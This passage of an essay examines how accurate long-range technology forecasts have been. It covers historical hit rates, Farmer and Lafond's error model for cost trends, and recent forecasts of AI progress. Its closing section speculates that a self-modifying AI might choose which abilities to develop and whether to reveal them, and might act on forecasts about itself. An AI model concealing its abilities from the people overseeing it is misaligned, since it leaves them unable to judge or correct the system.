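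In the same study, forecasts that extended a numerical trend did best. Of these, 49 per cent were correct, and the difference from expert opinion was highly significant. This is some evidence for relying on trends. However, all but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND report of 1964, so the comparison may reflect the weaknesses of that report, or its unusually bold subjects, more than those of experts in general.

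The studies disagree about how quickly accuracy declines with distance. Kott and Perconti cite earlier work from 2013 by Fye, Mullins and others, which used the same 30 per cent rule and found that 38 to 39 per cent of technology forecasts were right up to ten years ahead, but only 14 per cent beyond that. In Mullins's later study the rate hardly changed:

| Forecast period | Forecasts checked | Correct |
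|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

This doesn't mean that people can date an event 30 years away as precisely as one ten years away. The rule allows an error of nine years for a 30-year forecast, but only three years for a ten-year forecast.

Mullins also found that events were about equally likely to come earlier or later than predicted. But she could calculate this only for the 236 forecasts whose events had eventually happened. Many of the others were for events that still hadn't happened, and most of these would count as predicted too early. Forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic about timing than her result suggests.

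Muehlhauser studied the historical record to learn how far people can trust forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that he could learn very little from it. Besides the vague wording and the lack of a baseline, few forecasters had stated their confidence as a number, and few had much reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers. He thinks the better evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts political and economic questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and so knew how often a random choice would be right. The experts' accuracy was closer to chance on forecasts of mostly three to five years than on forecasts of one or two years, though the drop was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed. This is weak evidence about forecasts for 2050, but it doesn't support the idea that accuracy suddenly vanishes at some date.

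### How errors grow with time

For one kind of forecast, the extrapolation of a technology's cost, researchers have worked out how errors should grow and tested the answer. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from a generalised version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage every year. They write y for the logarithm of the cost and assume that

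yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. This model is a random walk with drift. A good year leaves the cost permanently lower, because the next year's change starts from the new level.

A forecaster who doesn't know μ can estimate it by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extend that average τ years into the future. The forecast will be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will occur in each of the τ years, and independent shocks add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, because it is an average of only m noisy changes, which gives it a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats that same error every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Together, the variance of the forecast error is

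K²(τ + τ²/m).

The table shows the two parts for a forecaster with 20 years of data, in units of K².

| Years ahead | From new shocks | From the estimated trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25/20 = 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 400/20 = 20 | 40 |

The typical error is the square root of the total, which is 2.5K after five years and about 6.3K after 20. So a forecast four times as far ahead has an error about two and a half times as large. The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. Beyond that point, not knowing the true trend adds more to the error than the new shocks do.

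Farmer and Lafond tested this by "hindcasting", which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Over longer periods, progress was also slightly slower than forecast.

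The cost of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10 per cent a year from 1980, and K was about 0.15. With 20 years of data and the squared error doubled, a forecaster should expect to be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 in a five-year forecast and 3.8 in a 20-year forecast. Yet the chance that panels will not be cheaper drops from about 17 per cent after five years to 7 per cent after 20, because the expected fall in the logarithm of the cost grows fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, which is faster than the typical error grows. Farmer and Lafond, who had 33 years of data, gave a chance of about 5 per cent that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

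These results probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement over the whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to drop. For several decades, experts on nuclear power in the United States predicted costs that were about a third of the actual ones.

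Experts on other energy technologies made the opposite mistake. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past cost forecasts for six technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Experts and extrapolation models both underestimated progress in almost every case, though the models came closer. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower cost ranges than the models.

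Trends in AI ability, such as METR's time horizons, are harder to extend, partly because the record is short. With three years of data, the formula gives a ten-year forecast a variance of 10 + 100/3, or about 43 in the same units, which is slightly more than that of a 20-year forecast based on 20 years of data. The formula also assumes that the drift, μ, stays the same. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the drift will change, and the expected errors will be larger than the past shocks imply.

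### Forecasts about AI

Early forecasts of AI were mostly too optimistic. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would more likely than not happen before 2000, and Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report included a forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. More recently, forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would advance.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on questions about the near future) what scores AI systems would reach on several tests. Four of these questions had come due by 2025. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. For example, the specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the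 superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

Both groups forecast poorly, but their errors on the four tests were not independent. The same improvement in language models raised the scores on all four, so anyone who underestimated it would get every question wrong. But in 2026, FRI concluded from results on newer tests that its typical expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

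People who expected very rapid progress have made the opposite error. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The group later graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on course. At that pace, a development predicted for April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028. But in the scenario AI accelerates its own development, so a slow first year doesn't imply that later years will be slow by the same proportion.

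Experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, while the best-known scenario of fast progress overestimated it. A forecaster might reasonably expect a pace between those two forecasts, but this is only a rough guide because it rests on a few years in which the pace of progress changed at least once.

Forecasts that are still open vary enormously:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
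|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic (May 2026) | AI builds its own successor without human involvement | about 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| FRI's superforecasters (spring 2026) | Artificial general intelligence | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
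| FRI's experts (spring 2026) | Artificial general intelligence | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. FRI asked its experts and superforecasters about a system that is better than a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more demanding than Metaculus's "weakly general AI". A person could accept August 2028 for weakly general AI and 2050 for FRI's system without contradiction.

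The FRI experts' median estimate of 2050 assumes that most of them will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and they gave that an 80 per cent chance. The implied chance by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40 per cent. This calculation combines the median answers to two questions, so it only approximates what a typical expert believes.

Even with these allowances, well-informed people disagree by decades, mostly about when AI will reach a given level of ability, and nobody has a good enough record of long-range AI forecasts to settle whom to believe. Very few of these forecasters have offered dates or probabilities for what such a system would do next, which is harder to predict if Wise's older predictions are typical.

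### A technology that makes choices

In every case from Rutherford to solar panels, people decided what to do with the technology. Kott and Perconti scored whether a weapon was ready and deliberately ignored whether armies used it, because use depends on politics and war. A self-modifying AI would make some of these decisions itself, including which of its abilities to develop, what to use them for, and perhaps whether to reveal them. We can learn little about such decisions from the record of past forecasts.

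A self-modifying AI could be harder to predict than earlier technologies were. Forecasters in the 1960s who misjudged automated shops at least knew from long experience that shoppers like low prices and dislike queues, even if they weighed these preferences wrongly. Forecasters of a new kind of AI might have no comparable experience of what it prefers, and the system could change before they gained any.

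People also adopt new technology slowly, which gives forecasters time. More than nine years passed between Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and the first reactor, so anyone following the physics could revise a forecast several times. An AI might test a new idea for improving itself within hours. It could also read forecasts about itself and act on them.

Yet if observers knew the AI's goal, its choices could be easier to predict than people's. Forecasting in 1967 whether automated shops would spread required knowing the tastes of millions of customers, the plans of competing companies and the response of trade unions. Suppose instead that a single AI ran every shop in a country with the sole aim of selling goods at the lowest possible cost. A forecaster could be fairly confident that it would automate the shops once machines became cheaper than staff, even without knowing how the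 machines would work. The forecaster would have one goal to consider instead of many conflicting ones, and a capable system would be less likely than a committee to miss the cheaper option.

But people did not know this much about the users of any past technology, and they do not now know this much about the goals of trained AI systems. The forecast would also require that the AI keep its goal and that no rival be strong enough to interfere. Even then, the forecaster might overlook a cheaper way to supply goods without shops, just as Gordon and Helmer foresaw a great store of information but not what people would do with it.
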